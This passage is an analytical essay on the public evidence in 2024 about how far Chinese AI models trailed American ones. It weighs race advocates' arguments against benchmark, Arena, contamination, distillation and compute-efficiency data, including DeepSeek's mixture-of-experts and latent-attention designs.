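# What was known in 2024 about Chinese AI capability, and what advocates of a race with China made of it

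## What was argued in 2024 and how a technological lead is measured

In 2024 some American technologists, investors and officials argued that the United States must build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before China does. They wanted Washington to help build data centres and power plants, protect AI companies' secrets from spies, restrict the chips that China could buy, and in one case set up a programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. How urgent this was depended partly on the gap between the best American and the best Chinese AI systems, and a fair amount of evidence about that gap was public at the time.

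A race advocate is someone who argued in 2024 that the United States must reach advanced AI before China and drew policy conclusions from that. The relevant period runs from January 2024 to 20 January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2025) released a model named R1 and claimed that it performed on par with o1, one of the strongest models of the American company OpenAI. The period ends there because anyone who argued about China's position afterwards could cite R1 as evidence.

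### The race advocates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for a race in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of knowledge work at least as well as people, as soon as 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person, to follow, and thought that whoever had it first would hold a decisive military advantage. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. His financial interest is a reason to check his numbers, though it doesn't refute him.

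The heads of two leading AI companies made related arguments. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

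Late in the year, officials and former officials made similar arguments. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI its first recommendation. All twelve members of the commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, voted for the report. Two weeks later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a co-author.

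The label fits some of these people better than others. Aschenbrenner and the commission spoke openly of a race. Altman and Amodei wrote mostly about a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, and both wanted a coalition to lead. They belong in the group because China was the obvious rival and both based policy proposals on that rivalry.

### Why the size of the lead mattered

Aschenbrenner treated a lead as time that the leading country could give up if it needed to. He thought the United States might have to slow down at some critical moment, say by six months, to make sure its systems were safe. With a two-year lead, it could do this and still be eighteen months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not slow down at all. Aschenbrenner compares these two leads in *Situational Awareness* and writes that the shorter one leaves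 "no margin at all for safety".

Aschenbrenner saw the American lead as a reason for urgency because it could be stolen. He believed that lax security at US AI companies was about to give it away, so he wanted tighter security immediately and thought the lead would allow for caution later. He also held that if progress became fast enough, a lead of only months could be decisive. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because if a few months can decide the outcome, almost no lead is long enough for a country to safely give up part of it for the sake of caution.

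Amodei asked for less. He wanted the democracies to have a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", which they could use to offer other countries a share in the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting their coalition.

Kannegieter objected that leaders who believe an existential contest will be over in three years can justify almost anything to win it, from nationalising AI companies to shutting out foreign researchers. If they have another ten years, these desperate measures lose their point. A government therefore learns little from an estimate of the lag in months unless it also has an estimate of how many months are left. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, rejected the strategy outright and argued that it runs against American security interests whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

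### Models, tokens, benchmarks and compute

The systems at issue are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage and, after further training, can answer questions and write software. A model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and companies charge for its use by the token. What the model has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run the weights. When a developer instead keeps the weights and sells access, outsiders can put questions to the model but cannot run their own copy.

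Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and its GPT-4 of March 2023 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. Most figures of this kind are outsiders' estimates, and Epoch labels the GPT-3 figure "confident" but the GPT-4 figure only "likely".

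A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing models. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43 per cent in July 2024 and people averaged 84 per cent, according to Kannegieter. Different benchmarks rank models differently, so Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released fifteen months later, has 130.0. The uncertainty range for GPT-4 is 118.6 to 130.4, so its upper end is above the central value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This uncertainty also applies to any lag estimated from the index to the nearest month.

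A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so a model can fall well behind the frontier within a year. A reasoning model is trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. The standard example is OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and DeepSeek developed R1 in response to it.

### The period in dates

- May 2024: a Chinese model passes GPT-4 for the first time, by Epoch AI's later reckoning.
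- 4 June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- 20 June 2024: Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- 25 July 2024: the Washington Post publishes Altman's column on who will control the future of AI.
- October 2024: Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*.
- 19 November 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sends its report to Congress.
- November 2024: DeepSeek shows a preview of R1, according to the technology magazine Verdict.
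- 4 December 2024: Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny publish their paper on "democratic advantage".
- 20 December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, the successor to o1.
- Late December 2024: DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.

### Four things that "behind" can mean

The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's report as describing the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies. Aschenbrenner, however, wrote that the United States was "well ahead" in AI. Neither phrase comes with a unit, and each could refer to at least four quantities, which can differ a lot for the same two countries on the same day.

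Catch-up lag is the time between the first American model to reach a level of capability and the first Chinese model to match it. Measuring it requires both release dates and a test that shows the two models are at the same level. The lag can be measured only after a Chinese model has reached that level. Until then, the time since the American model's release is only a minimum.

Epoch AI compares the two countries using a measure called "time since overtaken". For each day, its researchers take the ECI of the best Chinese model and calculate how long it had been since the leading American model last scored the same or worse, counting scores within one point as equal.

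An invented case shows how far apart the two can be. At the start both countries' best models score 40 on some test. After that only three models appear:

| Release date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year 1 | American model A | 50 |
| 1 January, year 2 | American model B | 60 |
| 1 April, year 2 | Chinese model C | 50 |

On 1 April of year 2, China matches the score of 50 that the United States reached on 1 January of year 1, so the catch-up lag is fifteen months. But 50 was still the best American score until B came out three months ago, so the time since overtaken is three months. The table supports both someone who wants to sound relaxed and says that China took well over a year to catch up, and someone who wants to sound alarmed and says that China now has what was America's best three months ago.

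If t(A), t(B) and t(C) are the three release dates, the catch-up lag is t(C) − t(A), and the time since A was overtaken, measured on the day C appears, is t(C) − t(B). The difference is t(B) − t(A), the twelve months during which A remained unbeaten in its own country. The two measures therefore differ most when the leader goes longest without improving on A.

Time since overtaken also changes abruptly. On 31 March of year 2, the best Chinese score is still 40, which the United States passed when A came out, so the measure is fifteen months. The next day it is three months. The 14-month gap that Epoch AI gives for the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 looks like a similar peak, since it is also the time between the two models' releases. Anyone who quotes such a figure should give its date.

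Aschenbrenner's argument about spending a lead depends on the catch-up lag at the current frontier, which neither number quite measures. In the example, this lag is the time China will take to reach 60, which nobody knows on 1 April. It is at least three months, because B appeared three months ago, and the fifteen months China took to reach the previous level can serve as a guess.

A gap in computing resources measures what goes into models rather than what comes out. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Converting a ratio like that into months requires an assumption about growth. If the leader multiplies its compute by four every year, a tenfold gap equals log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7 years. If it multiplies by ten, the same gap equals one year. The conversion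 also assumes that both sides get equally good models from equal compute. But Aschenbrenner expected American advances in training methods to provide an advantage, in a few years, equivalent to a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, provided that China did not steal them.

A gap in the rate of progress concerns whether the distance is growing or shrinking. If China in the invented case takes fifteen months to match a score of 50 and nine months to match 60, it is behind both times but catching up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* distinguishes level from rate for hardware, where Western chips remain better but Chinese ones are closing the gap on paper. Aschenbrenner's view of China depends on the same distinction. He rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American companies, but he still expected China to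 become a formidable competitor once its government made the effort, much as Google had looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 and was competing seriously a year and a half later.

The measured gap between the two countries also depends on the choice of test. SPAR (2026) compiled data on 447 models and found that the gap varies nearly fivefold with the metric.

### What outsiders could not see

Scores and release dates cover only the models that a company has chosen to show. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but, according to Epoch AI, gave outside developers access only on 16 April 2025. The catch-up lag for o3's level is therefore nearly four months longer when counted from the announcement than from developer access. That difference is longer than the entire "time since overtaken" in the invented case.

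There were only hints about models that nobody had announced. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, remarked in 2024 that the models behind closed doors were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, and Kannegieter cited this against the idea that the companies were hiding breakthroughs. But this was one executive's remark about one company at one moment. Outsiders had the same difficulty with Chinese models. DeepSeek previewed a version of R1 about two months before anyone could download the model. If a company in either country had a much better model in-house, the public scores understated that country's position, and there was no way to tell by how much.

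The number of AI chips China had was also unknown. Aschenbrenner thought China had shown it could make chips with 7-nanometre technology, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and that these were good enough for training large models. But he called how many it could make a critical open question, and he noted that people disputed the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Chinese companies also had foreign chips, which they had bought before the American export rules or obtained since, and the public had only estimates of those too.

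## Chinese models of 2024 and their test scores

Outsiders could only estimate how many chips China had, but they could look up its models' test scores. The models most relevant here came from Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), Tencent, DeepSeek, and 01.AI, a start-up that Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023. The companies reported most of the scores themselves, and critics had several reasons to distrust the figures.

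Four benchmarks come up often. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 school and university subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, MATH has problems from mathematics competitions, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. Each score is the percentage of correct answers.

### Nine releases, from Yi-34B to DeepSeek-V3

At the end of 2023, 01.AI's Yi-34B was one of the strongest open-weight models in the world, but it was still far behind GPT-4 in some fields. *Yi* (2024) reported a score of 76.3 on MMLU against 83.0 for GPT-4, but only 23.2 against 67.0 on HumanEval, a coding test. Yi-34B beat GPT-4 on C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, by 81.4 to 69.9. Its developers aimed to match GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, and conceded that open models still had a "huge gap" to GPT-4 in reasoning, code and mathematics.

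The last column of the table gives each Chinese model's score and, in brackets, the score of the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Release | Model | Parameters | Weights | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | Yi-34B (01.AI) | 34 billion | open | MMLU 76.3 (GPT-4: 83.0); MATH 14.4 (GPT-4: 40.2) |
| February 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | open | MMLU 77.5 (GPT-4: 86.4); MATH 34.1 (GPT-4: 45.8) |
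| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion, 21 billion active | open | MMLU 78.5 (GPT-4: 86.4) |
| May 2024 | Yi-Large (01.AI) | undisclosed | closed | GPQA 43.8 (GPT-4o: 51.9); MATH 62.6 (GPT-4o: 76.0) |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | open | MMLU 84.2 (GPT-4o: 88.7) |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | open | GPQA 49.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 57.8); MATH 82.7 (GPT-4o: 76.0) |
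| 16 October 2024 | Yi-Lightning (01.AI) | undisclosed | closed | GPQA 50.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 57.8); MATH 76.4 (GPT-4o: 76.0) |
| November 2024 | Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | 389 billion, 52 billion active | open | MMLU 88.4 (Llama 3.1 405B: 85.2) |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | open | GPQA 59.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version: 65.0); MATH-500 90.2 (same: 78.3) |

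A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and these are its "active" parameters. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The Yi-Large scores are for a preview version.

In early 2024 the Chinese companies didn't claim to have reached the frontier. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, described its best open model of February as "significantly trailing behind GPT-4-Turbo", which OpenAI had released the previous November. That spring Qwen released a larger version with 110 billion parameters and claimed only that the model could compete with Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

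DeepSeek-V2 changed some outsiders' minds. The day after its release, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in their chip-industry newsletter, in *OpenAI Is Doomed*, that it was better than Llama-3-70B and close to GPT-4, and that Chinese companies were "now competitive as well". Qwen2 followed a month later. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the 72-billion-parameter version's scores as 84.2 on MMLU, about two points below the figure OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 37.9 on GPQA, where random guessing among four answers would score 25.

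By then GPT-4 was an old standard of comparison. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a week after DeepSeek-V2, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. A Chinese company could make its model look closer to the frontier by choosing which models to compare it with. In early 2024, 01.AI and Qwen both gave GPT-4's HumanEval score as 67.0, OpenAI's figure from the original release, although GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale. In November Tencent compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with Llama 3.1 405B, which was the largest open American model but not the best American model overall. Tencent claimed rough parity with it, which was a real achievement.

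The most useful comparison for the autumn comes from 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (Wake, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which gives scores for Chinese and American models on the same tests. IFEval, in the last column, measures whether a model follows exact instructions, such as how long an answer should be.

| Model | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May) | 51.9 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
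| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 57.8 | 74.0 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July) | 53.0 | 67.7 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 (September) | 42.4 | 73.9 | 85.4 | 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September) | 49.1 | 82.7 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Yi-Lightning (October) | 50.9 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 81.9 |

The best Chinese score is about seven points ahead in mathematics and seven behind in science. In programming the Chinese models trail by 4.5 points, or about seven problems out of 164. A single figure for "the gap" would hide these differences between subjects. 01.AI's table is also more believable than most company tables, because it shows Alibaba's free model beating 01.AI's own paid one in three of the four columns, a result 01.AI had no commercial reason to invent.

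*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba's own report on the September models, claimed that the open 72-billion-parameter model could compete with Llama 3.1 405B, and that the closed Qwen2.5-Plus could compete with GPT-4o. 01.AI's figures broadly agree with the first claim. In them, the open model is well ahead of Llama in mathematics, slightly ahead in programming and somewhat behind on the other two tests.

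DeepSeek-V3 then beat GPT-4o on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported, though DeepSeek used the first version of GPT-4o, which was seven months old at the time. The comparison with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more mixed. V3 was well ahead in mathematics but behind on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real faults in software. DeepSeek reported scores of 42.0 for V3 and 50.8 for Claude on that test.

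### The reasoning previews of November

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Qwen released QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November. People usually compared these models on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 73.3 |
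| R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 65.2 |

These are the companies' own figures. Both Chinese models scored higher than o1-preview on AIME, but the 2024 edition has two papers of fifteen questions each, so R1-Lite-Preview's lead is between two and three questions. Both were clearly behind on GPQA. By these measures, the Chinese companies took about ten weeks to catch up with o1-preview in mathematics and had not yet caught up in science when these models appeared.

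On 12 September OpenAI reported a score of 74.4 on AIME for the full o1, which it did not release until December. The two Chinese previews therefore matched the weaker of two models that OpenAI already had. But DeepSeek called its model a "Lite" preview, so it may also have had a better one in-house.

Outsiders could check QwQ more thoroughly than R1-Lite-Preview. DeepSeek offered R1-Lite-Preview only through its chat service, with a daily message limit, and published neither weights nor a technical paper. People could type in problems and read the model's reasoning, but running a large benchmark that way was impractical. Qwen published QwQ's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could repeat Qwen's tests. Qwen warned that the model sometimes switched languages mid-answer or reasoned in circles.

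### How Chatbot Arena works, and what sixth place meant

Yi-Lightning attracted attention less for its benchmark scores than for its place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard then run by the research group LMSYS. A visitor types in any request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a rating R to every model, so that the ratings predict the votes as well as possible:

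P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only differences between ratings matter. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 per cent, and one with a 133-point lead about 68 per cent. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, at 1243, led Yi-34B, at 1110, by 133 points. Yi-34B was also seven points below GPT-3.5 Turbo at that time.

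On 16 October 2024, Yi-Lightning entered the list with a score of 1287, compared with 1285 for the first version of GPT-4o. The two were level: according to the formula, users would prefer Yi-Lightning in 50.3 per cent of votes.

The Arena used each rating's margin of error to assign ranks. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose margins lay entirely above its own. Yi-Lightning's sixth place therefore meant that five models were clearly better. Models could share a rank, as Yi-Lightning did with Grok-2 from the American company xAI. The rule slightly favoured new models. They had few votes and therefore wide margins, which were more likely to overlap with those of higher-rated models, so a new model could rank above an older one with the same rating.

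The headline at Yi-Lightning's launch was "sixth in the world". The models ranked above it all came from OpenAI and Google, so 01.AI tied with xAI for third place among companies. But the GPT-4o that Yi-Lightning had narrowly beaten was the May version, and OpenAI had a newer GPT-4o near the top of the list, as well as o1-preview. In TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), Lee counted the months from GPT-4o's release in May to his own model's in October, which measures only how long 01.AI took to catch up with one American model on one test.

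Yi-Lightning also ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Arena, although 01.AI's own tests had put Claude seven points ahead on GPQA, five on HumanEval and nearly seven on IFEval. Wake and colleagues noticed this disagreement and suggested that their team had paid more attention to people's judgement of the answers than to benchmarks, which may explain part of it. For instance, they hadn't forced the model to put its mathematical results in the format the tests expect.

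But users vote for the answer they prefer, and they can't always tell whether it is correct. 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning on people's preferences between answers and called this step key to its performance on the Arena. In August 2024 the Arena's operators added a second ranking that corrects for the length and layout of answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed higher in it. Tests in which one model grades another have a similar weakness. It is hard to believe that MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, measured ability when 01.AI reported 8.75 out of ten for Yi-Lightning and 6.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lowest score in a comparison that included 01.AI's own model from May.

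I think sixth place is good evidence that a Chinese company could make a chatbot that people liked about as much as the first version of GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence of ability in difficult science or programming.

### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions are on the internet, often with the answers, so they can end up in a model's training text and let it score well from memory. Critics suspected Chinese models in particular of this, but the clearest demonstration concerns an American one. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), GPT-4 solved all ten programming problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a newer set. The paper also found that the developers of only nine of the 30 models it examined had published enough for outsiders to judge the overlap between training and test data. The nine included GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.

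To limit contamination from benchmarks, 01.AI said it removed any Yi-Lightning training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with MATH, HumanEval or certain other benchmarks. This filter catches copied questions but not reworded ones. For the earlier Yi models, the company instead used a 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, which was less likely to be in their training data. Yi-34B did well on it.

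Researchers at the American data company Scale AI ran a stricter test in 2024. They wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and compared each model's scores on the old and new questions. A Yi model had the largest drop, about eight points or a quarter of its score. Its starting score was therefore roughly 32, which fits the small Yi-6B (32.5 in *Yi*) and not Yi-34B (67.2). So the largest drop was in a model that nobody had put forward as a rival to GPT-4.

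Evidence about the stronger models came only after 2024. When the 2025 edition of AIME appeared, DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 39.2 to 26.0 in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o dropped from 15 to 6. Across a larger group of mostly later models, Chinese ones lost about a fifth of their scores and Western ones about a tenth. In similar tests by another company, Vals, the two groups lost almost the same share. A fall on new questions doesn't prove that a company trained on the old ones, since a model may simply handle unfamiliar problems badly, but in either case the old score overstates how well the model solves new problems.

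Leaked test questions were a demonstrated problem for the whole field. It was plausible in 2024 that they inflated Chinese scores more than American ones, and the later evidence is mixed.

### Companies that mark their own work

A company that tests its own model chooses the benchmarks, the wording of the questions and the rules for marking, and these choices affect the scores even when nobody cheats. In early 2024, within about a month of each other, 01.AI gave GPT-4 a score of 83.0 on MMLU and 40.2 on MATH, while Qwen gave it 86.4 and 45.8. The 5.6-point difference on MATH is larger than many of the gaps people were arguing about. 01.AI explained that its results often differed from published ones because developers use different prompts and methods of extracting answers, and that it had copied published figures where they existed. Its tables therefore mix results from different procedures.

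Wake and colleagues also note that customers who use Yi-Lightning over the internet may get slightly lower scores than the company did, because the online service gives up some accuracy for speed. The company had tested a private copy on its own machines.

The same objection applies to American companies. Anthropic claimed 92.0 on HumanEval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 01.AI measured 88.3. On MATH, 01.AI's figure for Claude was higher than Anthropic's, at 74.0 against 71.1, so 01.AI was not simply giving its rival lower scores. The Chinese claims were easier to check in one respect, because seven of the nine models in the table of releases had open weights. A sceptic could repeat the tests on a copy of the model, which was impossible with GPT-4o or Claude.

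### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. If Chinese companies had distilled American models, their own models' scores would partly reflect American work.

In 2024, the distillation of American models by Chinese companies was mostly an allegation. After DeepSeek-V3 came out, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate distillation would explain this, but so would the large number of ChatGPT conversations posted on the internet, which any company might collect in its training data. OpenAI did not publicly accuse DeepSeek until late January 2025. The nearest thing to an admission came from 01.AI, whose researchers write that they used "multiple advanced models" to generate answers for training Yi-Lightning. They don't name the models, which may have been American, Chinese or both.

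American companies did this too. Patel and Nishball describe how Microsoft trained its small Phi models on large amounts of text from bigger models. They remark that the strategy works if the goal is to stay only slightly behind OpenAI.

That remark is the best guide to what distillation would mean for the American lead. A distilled model's score is still a valid measure of what the model can do. But a company that depends on distillation needs someone else to build a stronger model first, so its closeness to the leader is little evidence of whether it could overtake. The American government should have counted distilled models in full when estimating how soon China could match a new model, but discounted them when estimating what China would achieve without American models to learn from.

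The reasoning previews are harder to explain by distillation, which some people used to explain all the Chinese results. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps from users, as Lee pointed out to TMTPost, so competitors couldn't simply collect them and train on them. DeepSeek and Qwen still had models of the same kind within eleven weeks.

### Did Yi-34B copy Llama?

The dispute about Yi-34B began in November 2023 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. A developer with the username ehartford wrote that Yi had exactly the architecture of Meta's Llama, except that two tensors, or blocks of weights, had different names. He asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that existing software would work with the model. Richard Lin of 01.AI agreed, apologised and said the names had been left over from experiments through an oversight.

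The press treated the matter as more serious. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) quotes 01.AI as replying that its design followed the proven structure of GPT and drew on the industry's public results. In February 2024 the New York Times wrote that some of the technology in 01.AI's system came from Llama and that the company had built on it. This was a welcome example for race advocates because it suggested that China's best start-ups depended on technology that American companies gave away.

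EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, answered that the newspaper had misread the discussion. An architecture is a plan for how the parts of a model fit together, and nearly all language models use variations of one that Google researchers published in 2017. Meta had invented none of the later refinements in Llama 2. Most came from Google, and one, a method for tracking the position of words, came from a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology. The valuable parts of a model are its training data and its weights. Meta had disclosed almost nothing about the data, and 01.AI had assembled its own, 3.1 trillion tokens in English and Chinese. Even the developer who had started the discussion told the South China Morning Post that sharing architectures was normal (*Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*).

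The technical details support EleutherAI's account. Yi-34B has its own vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice the size of Llama's, and 60 layers with a width of 7,168. No Llama 2 model has those dimensions, so 01.AI could not simply have copied Meta's weights into it.

01.AI did reuse Llama's design, and says in *Yi* that it based its code on Meta's, although the renamed tensors had made this harder to see. Some participants in the original discussion thought this broke Meta's licence, which covered code as well as weights. A developer of Hugging Face's software replied that the licence did not cover Hugging Face's version of the code. Either way, the reuse has no bearing on whether Yi-34B's scores were genuine. It was also not typical of later models, since Patel and Nishball stressed that DeepSeek had not copied Western designs for V2.

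### What a careful reader could conclude

In June 2024, a reader could judge Chinese AI capability by Qwen2, DeepSeek-V2 and Yi-Large. Chinese companies had come close to the original GPT-4 on general knowledge about fifteen months after its release, and anyone could download two of the three models to check. By then, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had surpassed the original GPT-4. Any estimate of how long Chinese companies would need to match these newer models was a guess, with fifteen months as the only precedent, but it was reasonable to say that China was about a year behind. The scores showed that Chinese companies could build a model of GPT-4's class, but not that China had caught up.

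DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of December, scored 59.1 on GPQA, almost the same as the 59.4 that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. This suggests that Chinese models were about six months behind in science. In mathematics, V3 outscored every American non-reasoning model. Six months was a reasonable estimate of the lag from the information available at the time, and Epoch AI later calculated an average of seven months since 2023.

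The doubts about Chinese scores make this estimate less certain, but probably not by years. In DeepSeek's figures for GPQA, the best American score among ordinary models rose from 49.9 for GPT-4o in May to 65.0 for Claude in October, or about three points a month. If we take eight points off V3's score, as much as the worst-affected Yi model lost on fresh arithmetic questions, the lag grows by a little under three months. The calculation is crude because eight points on one test needn't correspond to eight on another.

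Chinese capability was hardest to judge in reasoning models. The Chinese previews had matched o1-preview in mathematics within ten or eleven weeks of its release, but on 20 December OpenAI announced o3 and claimed scores of 96.7% on AIME and 87.7% on GPQA. No Chinese company had shown scores close to these, though most outsiders could not yet check OpenAI's figures.

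## How much computing power the Chinese models needed

Test scores measure how good a model is, but not how much computing power it took to train. Computing power mattered because American policy relied on keeping advanced chips away from China. Suppose one company needs 8,000 chips for three months to train a model, and another can train an equally good one in the same time with 2,000. If an export rule leaves each with 3,000 chips, the second company can still finish in three months, but the first needs eight. Evidence that a Chinese company was efficient was therefore also evidence that a chip shortage would hurt it less than its rivals might hope.

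Efficiency is a ratio of results to computing power, so any doubt about the test scores also applies to claims about efficiency. The public evidence also came mostly from one company, DeepSeek, which published detailed papers on V2 in May 2024 and on V3 in December. V3 kept V2's two main design changes.

### Mixture-of-experts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part relates a token to the tokens before it. The feed-forward part then processes each token by itself, and it holds most of the parameters. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward part. A mixture-of-experts model splits that part into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few.

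DeepSeek (2024) describes how this works in its technical report on V3. At each layer the token is a long list of numbers. The model scores how well the token suits each expert by comparing this list with one it has learned for that expert. It then runs the token through the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. V2 had about 160 experts and chose six for each token, so it used 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters, or 9 per cent. V3 chooses eight out of 256 and uses 37 billion of 671 billion, or 5.5 per cent.

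Other companies had built mixture-of-experts models before. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts, so that each could specialise more narrowly. Choosing six experts out of 160 allows billions of combinations, compared with 28 when choosing two out of eight. DeepSeek also added shared experts that process every token, so that the specialised ones do not all have to learn the same things.

In this design, a model can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so that the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. For V3, DeepSeek instead added a small positive or negative number to each expert's score, which affected only whether the model chose that expert. After every training step, the software lowered this number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused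 ones.

The other drawback is traffic, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens must travel between them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) estimates that just sending V3's tokens to their experts would have taken more than 11 days if all the traffic had gone over the slow links between servers. Sending the results back and the rest of the training procedure would have multiplied this several times, but the whole run lasted only 55 days. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four servers and scheduled the traffic to overlap with the arithmetic. The H800 made the problem harder, since Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with American export rules.

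### Multi-head latent attention

The second change concerns the model's record of the text so far. For every token, the attention part computes "keys" and "values". When the model produces a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys to find the relevant parts of the text, then combines the corresponding values. The model stores all the keys and values in memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again each time. The cache grows with every token, and in long conversations it can limit how many users a chip can serve.

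DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version. If h is the list of numbers that represents a token, the model first computes a much shorter list c, and later rebuilds the keys k and values v from it:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

The three W's are tables of parameters that the model learns in training. The model keeps only c and a small extra key that records the token's position. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, puts the memory required at 5–13 per cent of the usual amount. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives a saving of 93.3 per cent, which leaves 6.7 per cent, within that range. At 6.7 per cent, memory that once held the records of ten long conversations can hold about 150.

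DeepSeek's method of saving memory required extra arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, attention in V3 takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's experiments suggested that the method gave better results than other ways of saving memory, though Epoch was unsure how far to trust the experiments.

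Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic for each token in training and in use. Latent attention explains little of the saving in training compute. It mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run, which helped DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024. A country short of chips benefits from both techniques, because it needs chips to serve users as well as to train models.

### Early reactions to V2

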